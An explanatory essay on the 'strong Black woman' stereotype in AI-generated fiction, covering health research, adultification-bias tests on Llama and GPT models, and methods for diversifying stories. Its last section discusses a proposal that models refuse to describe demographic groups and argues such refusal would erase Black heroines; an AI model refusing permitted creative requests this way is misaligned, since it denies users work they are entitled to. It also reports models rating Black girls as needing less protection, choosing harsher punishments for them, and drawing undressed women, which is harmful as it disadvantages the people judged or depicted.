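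Erving, McKinnon and colleagues (2024) found that Black women in early midlife had worse mental health when they both had serious money worries and felt they had to be strong (*High Financial Strain in Combination with Internalized Expectations to "Be Strong"*). The sample was apparently the 390 women, aged 30 to 46, described in *Black Women as Superwomen?* (2025). A heroine who triumphs despite her poverty faces the same two conditions, but her story may end before it shows any harm to her mental health.

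All of these results are correlations. Hiding one's feelings may cause depression, but depression can also make people withdraw and hide their feelings. Something else may also cause both. Discrimination is an obvious candidate, since it is distressing and may convince a woman that she has to be strong.

### Declining help

*The Consequence of the Cape* describes women who took on responsibilities for their families and communities, often without support in return. One woman compared the ideal to wearing a superhero's cape, and said a woman wearing it will do what she has to "even with a broken arm and two broken legs".

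*Contextualizing Help-Seeking Attitudes and Help-Seeking Intention* tested whether such women are less likely to want professional help. The researchers asked 167 Black college women (average age 22) how likely they were to see a mental health professional if they had a problem, then compared the answers with their scores for the five parts of the superwoman schema.

Women who suppressed their emotions were less likely to intend to seek help (r = −0.26), and so were those who resisted being vulnerable (r = −0.27). Here r is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that one measure can account for in the other:

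(−0.27)² ≈ 0.07, or 7%

The remaining 93% has to do with other things. The researchers mention cost, stigma, mistrust and bad experiences with therapists as reasons Black Americans avoid treatment. The connection was weaker among women who thought well of therapy, so improving other women's opinion of therapy might help even if they kept the ideal.

The obligation to look strong was almost uncorrelated with the intention to seek help (r = −0.02). On this evidence, a woman can want to appear strong and still be willing to see a therapist. But the survey measured intentions, and some women who intend to get help never do.

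*The "Strong Black Woman" Paradox* (James, 2024) draws on telephone or video interviews with 61 Black women who had had breast or ovarian cancer or had a relative with it. Several talked about the importance of looking strong during the illness, and some patients had turned down help. They hoped that future patients would be more willing to show vulnerability and would get enough support. Participants also suggested that the stereotype might contribute to racial differences in outcomes for these cancers.

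In *Intersectionality Impacts Survivorship*, a study of African American breast cancer survivors, one woman waited a year to tell her children that she was ill because she didn't want to hurt them. Another was proud that she had kept looking after her sister and family while she was very sick. Both women were protecting people they loved, and calling either a victim of a stereotype would be too simple.

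Others resented the expectation. A 60-year-old woman of mixed ethnicity, interviewed in England for *Applying the Intersectionality Lens to Understand Minority Ethnic Women's Experiences*, didn't hide her need for support, but many people told her she was strong and would be fine. This annoyed her. "I've got cancer. I'm fragile, I don't have to be strong," she said.

These interviews show how the ideal can keep a patient from getting help, but not how often this happens or whether it delays treatment. Poor care also has other causes. In the English study, a 38-year-old Black African woman could see that the skin of her breast was dimpled like orange peel, a possible sign of cancer. Her surgeon didn't recognise it and, she felt, gave her no chance to point out other symptoms. She had hidden nothing, and teaching the surgeon what breast cancer looks like on dark skin would have helped her more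 than any change in fiction.

Even if all three steps of the argument hold, the effect of stories on any one reader could be tiny, because the effects in a simple chain multiply:

effect of stories on health = (stories → expectations) × (expectations → hiding) × (hiding → health)

Suppose each link has a strength of 0.3 on the scale of a correlation, slightly more than the help-seeking results. The combined effect is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. A study would need about 11,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size. The effect could still matter if millions of people read the stories, but it would account for only a small part of any one woman's health.

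### Black girls and protection

People may also fail to protect someone because they assume she can look after herself. Adultification is the tendency to see Black girls as more mature than other girls their age. Castleman and Korolova list the strong Black woman among the stereotypes behind it, along with the angry and the hypersexual Black woman. They cite research linking adultification to more school suspensions and juvenile detention.

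Between November 2024 and April 2025, they tested whether Llama and GPT models had the same bias. They asked each model to rate Black, white, Asian and Latina girls from 1 to 5 on seven traits related to adultification, including "does not need protection", "mature", "defiant" and "sassy". They repeated each question 50 times and averaged the seven traits. Six of the seven models rated Black girls higher than white girls, and GPT-4o rated them lower. Llama-3.1-70B's average rating was 4.83 for Black girls and 3.10 for white girls.

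But most of the models also rated Black girls higher on "sweet", "kind" and "gentle", which served as a baseline. Across the models, the gap between Black and white girls was 0.62 points for the adultification traits and 0.43 for the baseline traits. Only the difference, 0.19 points, is specific to adultification. The rest may reflect a tendency to give Black girls higher scores on any trait. And because the adultification average mixes "does not need protection" with "sassy", it can't show how much lower the models rated Black girls' need for protection.

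In Castleman and Korolova's other test, which was closer to a real decision, a model wrote profiles of two girls of different races and then decided what should happen to each, for example after trouble at school. The models chose harsher consequences for Black girls more often than for white girls. In a separate experiment, human reviewers judged Black girls to look older than white girls in pictures generated by Meta's model and Playground, but not in those from Stable Diffusion or FLUX.

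These results concern models that judge or draw girls, and none of them came from fiction. They suggest a more direct route to harm. If a school used such a model to help decide on punishments, a Black girl could be worse off even if nobody had ever read a generated story.

### How strength can help

BET also quoted Abrams as saying that the ideal helps women cope with hard circumstances, helps families and communities survive, and makes women feel connected to their culture. Thomas's review of the research calls the ideal paradoxical because it can damage Black women's health while encouraging resilience.

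Some biological evidence supports both sides of the paradox. Allen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Racial discrimination, the superwoman schema, and allostatic load*, studied 208 African American women between 30 and 50 in the San Francisco Bay Area. The researchers scored allostatic load, the wear on the body from long-term stress, using measurements such as blood pressure, blood sugar and body mass index, with high values counting as a risk. They then examined how the link between discrimination and this score varied with a woman's attitude to strength.

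Among women who felt a strong obligation to look strong, those who had experienced more discrimination had no more bodily wear than the others. Among women who felt little such obligation, bodily wear was highest at moderate levels of discrimination. More surprisingly, women who often suppressed their emotions had less bodily wear the more discrimination they reported. A drive to succeed and an obligation to help others strengthened the association between discrimination and bodily wear.

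The table compares these results with those of the college survey.

| Part of the ideal | Intention to seek professional help (167 students) | Bodily wear under discrimination (208 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Looking strong | No clear connection (r = −0.02) | Less |
| Suppressing emotions | Lower (r = −0.26) | Less |
| Resisting vulnerability | Lower (r = −0.27) | No clear difference |
| Drive to succeed | No clear connection (r = −0.03) | More |
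| Helping others | No clear connection overall (r = −0.08) | More |

The parts of the stereotype linked to less willingness to seek help differ from those linked to more wear on the body. Suppressing emotions was linked to less willingness to seek help, but also to less wear on the body. Allen and colleagues suggest that holding in anger may spare the body from repeated arousal when discrimination is frequent and a woman can't stop it. The same habit could keep her from telling a therapist about the discrimination.

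Allen and colleagues' results need confirming. They describe the work as exploratory, and none of the five parts was correlated with allostatic load on its own. Four were connected to it, but only in combination with discrimination. The connection for suppressing emotions appeared in a straight-line analysis, but the other three appeared only when the analysis allowed for curves, and with 208 women some of those curves could be due to chance. The researchers also note that a fall in the score at high levels of discrimination may mean that a woman's body can no longer respond properly to stress, so a low score isn't always a sign of health. Like the surveys, the study found correlations, so it can't show that a woman who started hiding her feelings would become healthier.

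### The case for heroines who resist

The strongest reason to keep writing these stories is that racism is real. Of the women in Allen and colleagues' study, 73% had experienced discrimination on the street or in another public place, 67% from the police or courts, 67% at work and 61% at school. Many of them might find it hard to believe in a heroine who never faces racism. If a model left racism out of every story about a Black woman, the stories would also omit a large part of Black women's history.

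The woman who resists is also partly Black women's own creation. Allen and colleagues trace her back to Sojourner Truth, a formerly enslaved woman who, in a speech from about 1851, described working as hard as a man and bearing the lash as well as one. Trudier Harris has shown that Black authors have written strong heroines for generations, and someone who asks for a story about a Black woman may be hoping for one. Calling such a heroine a stereotype can be condescending to readers who recognise their grandmothers in her.

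A story in which a Black woman defeats her enemies may be better than one in which she is absent or helpless. In the 500,000-output audit, models that were free to choose their characters rarely chose recognisably Black women, and often made minority characters the ones who needed rescuing. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out a similar risk for chatbots that take on a racial identity. A chatbot that behaves the same whatever its supposed race may erase differences that matter to people and fall back on the behaviour of the dominant group.

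Some of the health research supports this position. Wanting to look strong had no clear connection with avoiding therapy, and it seemed to protect the physical health of women who faced discrimination. Holding in feelings is the part of the stereotype most clearly associated with depression, but it is also the part that researchers have found least often in models' fiction. Readers don't learn to hide their distress from a heroine who confronts racists, cries about it and phones her sister.

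The stories are still not entirely harmless. Their heroines often have a duty to inspire others and a determination to succeed against the odds. These resemble the two attitudes that were associated with more wear on the body among women who faced discrimination. This doesn't show that reading about such a heroine raises a woman's blood pressure, but a story that presents those attitudes as purely rewarding leaves out a possible risk to health.

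### When it is the only story

Bonil and colleagues accept much of this defence. They write that the stories promote resistance and empowerment, and say they don't want to disqualify them. In their view, the harm begins when models offer nothing else, because constant repetition of the fight against racism suggests that a Black woman's life consists of resisting oppression, with "no room for other forms of experience or fulfillment". They point to a lack of stories in which she is privileged or holds power.

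This reply places the fault in the collection of stories rather than in any one story. The test is whether the same model would also write about an Ana who inherits a vineyard or cheats at cards, so nobody has to decide whether the original Ana should have stood up to the people who threw stones at her.

The harm also depends on how many stories a person reads. Suppose a model uses the pattern in 90% of its stories about Black women, and a reader asks for five. The chance that all five fit the pattern is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At a rate of 30%, the chance would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. A reader can't tell these rates apart from a single story, but a teacher whose class of thirty hands in generated stories could. The pupils may also have read few other books that could correct the impression these stories give.

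Most adults have other sources of fiction. Someone who reads novels by Black women knows that Black women can be funny, vain or bored, whatever a chatbot writes. Even if a model writes only this story, its users may read others. The objection would be stronger if people got more of their fiction from models, or if publishers and television producers did.

Another objection doesn't depend on any effect on readers. Researchers distinguish allocative harm, in which a system gives one group less of something such as jobs or medical care, from representational harm, in which it demeans or stereotypes a group. If a model writes about white women starting over by the sea and Black women carrying their ancestors' struggle, one can call that unfair even if the stories have no effect on readers. This objection doesn't require health research, but it does require good evidence about the stories. The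 Brazilian studies provide better evidence that the stories differ in subject matter than that Black women appear in a narrower range of them.

### Testing it on readers

Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring people's reactions, although they studied AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner) rather than stories. They interviewed 12 people who already used AI companions and had them talk to a chatbot whose race and gender could be set in advance.

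The participants disagreed about what counted as a stereotype. Some disliked obvious signs of race but still expected the companion's answers to be culturally distinctive. Some expected stereotypes, and their reactions were mixed when the chatbot didn't produce them. People used these companions to find something familiar from their own background or to hear what they saw as another group's point of view. Twelve people can't represent users in general, but their answers suggest that no single version of a Black character would satisfy everyone.

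Other reactions have been harsher. Wang and colleagues describe Liv, a character that Meta introduced on Instagram and Facebook in 2023 as a "proud Black queer momma of two". Liv was cheerful and proud of her culture, and talked about celebrating Juneteenth and about her mother's collard greens and fried chicken. When the profile went viral in 2025, critics called it a caricature, and Meta shut it down. Praise and warmth therefore do not guarantee that people will feel well represented. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which speakers of African American English preferred a model that used standard American English to one that imitated their own speech.

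A fairly simple experiment could test whether these stories affect readers. Researchers would randomly assign people to three groups, each of which would read ten generated stories about Black women. In the first group's stories, every heroine would inherit her strength, defeat racism and inspire her community. The second group's stories would have ordinary plots, and the third group would read a mixture. Afterwards, everyone would read about a new Black woman with an illness or a heavy workload and judge how much help she needed. Black women in the study would also say how willing they were to ask for help themselves. Because of the random assignment, a difference between the groups would be evidence that the stories caused it, which the surveys can't provide.

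The mixed group would test Bonil and colleagues' reply directly. If they are right, stories of strength should do little harm when readers also read other kinds of stories.

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between groups (d = 0.2, or 0.2 standard deviations), the researchers would need about 400 people in each of the three groups, or 1,200 in all. To study the effect on Black women separately, they would need at least another 1,200 participants, all Black women.

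Researchers should also measure what readers gain. Some may feel proud or encouraged after reading ten stories of resistance, and some may enjoy them more than ten stories about clock repair. An experiment that measured only harm could miss the reasons many women value these stories.

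## Can a model be made to write other stories?

Users can get a different story about a Black woman by describing the one they want. Getting varied stories from a short prompt is harder, and asking the model to remove the bias from a finished story doesn't seem to help. Researchers have found several ways to make generated fiction more varied, but no known study has measured whether any of them reduces the strong Black woman stereotype.

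### GPT-4o and the Atlantic breeze

After analysing the 82 stories, Bonil and colleagues tested whether the models could correct them. They gave a model a story, asked "Is there any bias in the text?" and had it comment on what it found. Then they told it, "Rewrite it to remove the bias". For part of the test they used ChatGPT's Canvas mode, which opens a text in an editing window beside the chat.

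The printed examples come from *The Journey of Amina*, GPT-4o's story about the village girl who becomes a tailor in Lagos. In the opening, Amina stands on her grandmother's porch in a breeze from the Atlantic, and the depths of the ocean mirror "her own resilience". GPT-4o's comment was that the word "Atlantic" might make the story less relatable for readers who don't know that coast.

GPT-4o also flagged the contrast between a "bustling city" and "dusty roads" as possibly implying that cities are better than villages. The rewritten passage drops "bustling" and the dusty roads, and changes "Lagos" to "the city". The sentence in which Amina hopes to inspire her younger cousins and the village girls is unchanged. GPT-4o then flagged the new version for putting Amina's future "beyond reach from her small village".

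The rewrite removed details that made the story particular but kept the duty to inspire. Bonil and colleagues concluded that the models treat almost anything specific as a possible bias, and that when they correct a text, they only paraphrase it or delete details.

The failure may have had more to do with the prompt than with the model. The prompt didn't mention the other stories or explain what the bias was, so GPT-4o searched Amina's story alone for anything that might offend or exclude a reader. Like a rater who sees only one story, it had no way to tell that the range of plots was narrow.

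The paper doesn't report how many stories went through this test, and its examples come from one model in 2024. A more informative test would have been to tell the model that its last ten stories about Black women were all about overcoming prejudice, and ask for one that wasn't.

### Asking for a particular story

Lutz and colleagues suggest that short labels lead to stereotypes because, in the training data, a phrase like "a Hispanic woman" may be more closely tied to generalisations about the group than a name is. A user could therefore introduce the heroine by her name, her work and her problem, and mention her race only in passing. For example, a prompt might ask for a comedy about Denise, a Black locksmith who cheats at cards and has just lost to her mother.

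Personal details alone may not be enough. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues gave models an occupation and other facts about a Black person, the personas still centred on race. But they asked for self-descriptions, which have no plot. A prompt that supplies the plot leaves less room to invent a struggle against racism, although the model could still write that Denise inherited her skill with locks from her ancestors.

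Asking a model for something different works less well. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) gave 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Judges read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. In 28 of these comparisons, the first story was by a model, and one of the others was by a different model and one by a person. The judges chose the other model's story 91% of the time.

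The researchers then showed each model the stories it and other models had already written for the prompt, and asked for one as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but the models' stories were still far more like one another than like the human ones. In a separate test on OLMo models, a higher temperature made a clear difference only to the version from before preference training.

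Asking a model for a different story also doesn't specify what should change. The model could move the story to Mars and still write about a strong Black woman who defeats racists by drawing on her grandmother's courage.

### Showing a model its own tally

Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, developed a method that does give the model information about a whole batch of stories. They used it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, with stories about people in 25 groups of occupations:

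1. The model writes 24 stories about people in one occupation, and the researchers count the characters by gender and ethnicity.
2. They show the model the count and ask why it came out that way.
3. They ask for 24 new stories with a balanced cast, and include the model's explanation in the prompt.

In one explanation, Claude wrote that many managers in its stories were white or Asian because of Western media and literature. Such explanations may not give the real cause. The researchers treat them as text that can improve the next prompt and don't assume they show how the model reasons.

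They compared the method with a plain request for stories and a simple request for equal representation. The table shows how many of the 25 occupations had exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | Plain request | Request for balance | Balance and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

The explanation helped only Claude. In the other two models, just asking for balance gave better results.

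The method did better when the researchers looked at gender and ethnicity together. They divided each group's share of the characters by the share it would have if all eight groups were equal:

representation ratio = actual share / equal share

An equal share is 3 of every 24 stories. With the simple request for balance, Claude's average ratios ranged from 0.5 to 1.8, so its most common group had between five and six stories. The explanation narrowed the range to between 0.7 and 1.3, or about two to four stories. GPT-4 Turbo improved much less, with its highest ratio falling from 2.0 to 1.8.

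Even this improvement may not come from the explanations. Unlike the simple request, the final prompt asked for balanced genders "within each ethnicity", which is exactly what the ratio measures. That phrase alone might have produced the improvement.

The method also counts who appears in the stories, but not what happens to them. A batch with three Black women would get a perfect score even if all three inherited their strength from their grandmothers. Most of the stories were only one to three sentences long, so they had little plot to examine. But the same steps could work with a different count. Researchers could tell a model that 18 of its 24 Black heroines had fought racism, compared with one of its 24 white heroines, and then ask for a new batch. That would give the model the information that GPT-4o lacked when it criticised the Atlantic.

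### Rolling dice for the plot

Another approach is to ask for several stories at once, so that the model can avoid repeating what it has just written. In a version called Verbalized Sampling, the user also asks the model to estimate how probable each story is and to favour improbable ones.

Results for Verbalized Sampling are mixed. *Creative Priming* (2026) compared it with its own method, in which a separately trained model first writes creative cues. Verbalized Sampling produced more variety in all four models tested, but it lowered an automatic quality score for both GPT models, from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. The two methods together gave the best combined scores. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on a set of simple questions, Verbalized Sampling did about as well as or slightly worse than asking for all the answers at once.

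Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, leave the choice to chance. Their method has four steps:

1. The model lists the decisions that will shape the story, such as its setting, main character and ending.
2. It lists several options for the first decision, and a random-number generator picks one.
3. It does the same for each later decision, taking the earlier choices into account.
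4. It combines the choices into several plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the story.

The generator matters because models tend to pick options near the middle of their own lists. Geng and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.8, using a score that estimates the effective number of different stories in a set. The score covers eight features, including premise, main character and resolution, and excludes poor-quality stories. In sets of 128 stories, the score was 10.1 with the generator and 6.8 when Claude made the choices itself.

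This method addresses the stereotype more directly than most, because it varies the premise and the ending, where much of the pattern lies. But its success would depend on the lists. Suppose the model lists ten problems that a Black heroine might face, and each is equally likely to be chosen. If one of them is racism, about 10% of the stories will be about racism. If six are different forms of racism, about 60% will be.

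Geng and colleagues didn't test prompts about race. A researcher could start by asking a model to list problems for a Black heroine and for a white one, and comparing the lists. This would be much quicker than reading hundreds of stories, and would show whether the model can generate other plots but rarely uses them.

### Further training on fiction

Prompting methods help only people who use them, unless a developer builds them into a chatbot. Changing the model itself would also help a pupil who types one short sentence. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training reduces variety. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) describes an attempt to restore it with more training.

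They began with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on 18 million tokens of fiction. This version was poor at following instructions, so they added back part of what post-training had changed in the original model:

new model = base model after fiction + 0.6 × (original assistant − original base model)

The subtraction isolates the effect of the original post-training. Adding all of it back would have made the stories more alike again, but adding back too little left the model unable to write acceptable ones. Even with 0.6 of it added back, only 11% of the stories were complete.

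Reinforcement learning then raised that figure to 98%. The model wrote ten stories for each prompt and got a reward for spreading them across nine genres, three styles and three tones, and for using different names. Only stories that met a basic standard of quality earned this reward, so the model couldn't gain by writing stories that were varied but incoherent.

Ten stories for one prompt covered about two of the nine genres on average before the extra training, and between three and four afterwards. Human raters gave the new model's sets of stories 3.9 out of 5 for variety, compared with 3.0 for the better of two rival methods, and its stories matched the best rival's in quality. The same training made the stories from Google's Gemma-2-9B more varied, though by less. Both are small models from 2024, and the researchers didn't test larger ones.

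This training could leave the stereotype untouched. Stories about a detective who hears her ancestors and a comic astronaut who inspires schoolgirls would count as varied because their genres and characters' names differ, even though both heroines fit the stereotype. Developers would also need to reward variety in the heroine's main problem, and check that the problems given to Black and white women had become more similar.

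The choice of fiction matters too. Some of it came from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older, out-of-copyright books. The researchers filtered out toxic language, but such a filter may not catch the Mammy stereotype of a cheerful, devoted servant. More old fiction could make a model's stories more varied but also bring back that stereotype.

### When people direct the model

People who already know what story they want can supply the variety themselves. *What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (Li, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme at a youth centre in Pittsburgh. Over seven weekends between January and March 2025, ten Black girls aged 10 to 12 invented stories and used AI tools, including ChatGPT, to develop and illustrate them. The organisers drew on Afrofuturism, a cultural movement that imagines Black futures through technology and science fiction.

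The girls' characters included "a girl alien with boho braids", "an African rich girl wearing Jordan shoes" and a 14-year-old rock star who rebels to make the world normal again. The girls also put familiar things in their stories, such as gyms, campsites and Stanley water bottles. The rich girl in Jordans is the kind of privileged heroine that Bonil and colleagues found missing from the models' stories.

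The pictures took more work. The girl who invented the rock star asked for "light skin", which Black Americans often use to describe lighter-skinned Black people, and got a picture of a white girl. Asking for "light chocolate skin" came closer to what she wanted. But when she asked to see the character's whole body, the character turned white again and stayed white until she specified "an African girl". Another participant asked for darker skin more than six times before she changed her wording to "make her look like an African American".

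Li and colleagues examined what the girls made, but they didn't count plots or compare the stories with what ChatGPT would have written unaided. The organisers had encouraged the girls to imagine Black girls as leaders in technology, so some heroism was likely. Afrofuturism also often honours African ancestors. A story from the programme could therefore share traits with the stereotype, but the girl who wrote it would have chosen them.

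Adult experts have had similar trouble with pictures. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researcher Works to Analyze and Reduce Stereotypes of Black Girls* describes how Jennifer Turner, a professor of literacy education, and her niece Amani Danridge-Boston used ChatGPT to make an image for a lecture. They wanted it to show a Black girl who faces several kinds of discrimination but shapes her own future. In their design, she stands at the meeting point of several roads that represent forms of oppression.

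In early rounds, ChatGPT drew young Black women partly or wholly undressed, so Turner and Danridge-Boston began to specify clothes. In some later images, the women's dresses were made of the same wavy, coloured lines as the roads. The researchers saw the strong Black woman stereotype in these images because the woman was literally wearing her oppression. Turner said that Black girls should instead "be clothed in joy, liberation, happiness and authenticity". In the fourth round, the researchers accepted an image in which lines close in on the girl's body but her face is untouched and surrounded by light.

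Someone else might think the dress simply matches the figure to the background, and the theme of oppression came from the researchers' own request. The nudity is harder to explain away. The researchers' experience suggests that careful prompting can work, but it takes patience and an eye for stereotypes, and a parent who wants a bedtime story will probably accept the first one the model writes.

### When a correction removes the character

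Developers could spare users this effort by changing what a model writes by default. But a model that simply avoided race might stop writing recognisably Black women at all.

*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) found signs of a similar problem with gender. The researchers had six models continue a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a farm. The prompt didn't give the animal's gender, and the researchers checked the pronouns in 23,800 continuations to see whether the models added one. An earlier survey gave 1,327 people almost the same task, but only with the river.

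| Stories by | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, all four settings | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% |
| Models, river only | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% |
| People, river only | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |

The river stories give the fairest comparison. In them, the models used masculine pronouns less often than people did, but they also wrote almost no feminine characters. Among characters with a gender, 92% were masculine in the models' stories, compared with 75% in the human ones. Walsh told the University of Washington (2026) that the companies seem to use neutrality to avoid bias, and have "basically erased female animal characters" as a result.

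That explanation is a hypothesis, since the researchers could test only finished models. Differences between models also complicate it. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals masculine, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4o, so OpenAI's newer model was less neutral. The human participants weren't a typical sample, because they followed a data journalism site and chose to take part.

The risk is probably greater with race than with animals' gender. Many American readers treat white as the default, so they will assume a heroine is white if the story doesn't state her race. Finkley and colleagues recommend distributing possibilities more evenly among characters instead of suppressing identity. For Black women, that would mean adding comedies, romances and quarrels over insurance to the stories of resistance. The stories would still be formulaic if every Black heroine were given a studio by the sea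 instead.

### Refusing the request

"Marked Personas", which collected 2,700 personas from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, argues for a more drastic option, in which a model recognises that it can't describe a member of a demographic group without relying on stereotypes, and declines to do so.

Their argument is most convincing for the prompt they studied. "Describe a Black woman" specifies only race and gender, so almost anything the model adds will be a generalisation. If a company wants to use the answer instead of interviewing real customers, a refusal could prevent a bad decision.

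Fiction is different because an invented woman doesn't have to represent anyone else. A novelist who asks for a Black detective wants one character, and the model can make up her habits and secrets as it would for any other detective. Refusal would also do the most harm to the people the policy is meant to protect. The girls in Pittsburgh had to state their heroines' race repeatedly because ChatGPT kept drawing white girls, and a model that declined such requests would have left them with only white heroines.

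Refusing to write about Black women on request would also make them scarcer in generated fiction. Models rarely write about them when a prompt leaves race open, so most of the Black heroines that users see probably come from requests that name their race. A model that refused those requests but still wrote about "a woman" would treat whiteness as the only identity that needs no justification.

A milder alternative would be for the model to respond to a bare request by asking what sort of story the user wants, or by offering a few premises, perhaps a comedy about a card cheat and a family saga set during segregation. Some users would find the extra step annoying, and the premises could be stereotyped too. But a user who wanted a story about strength and ancestors could still ask for one.
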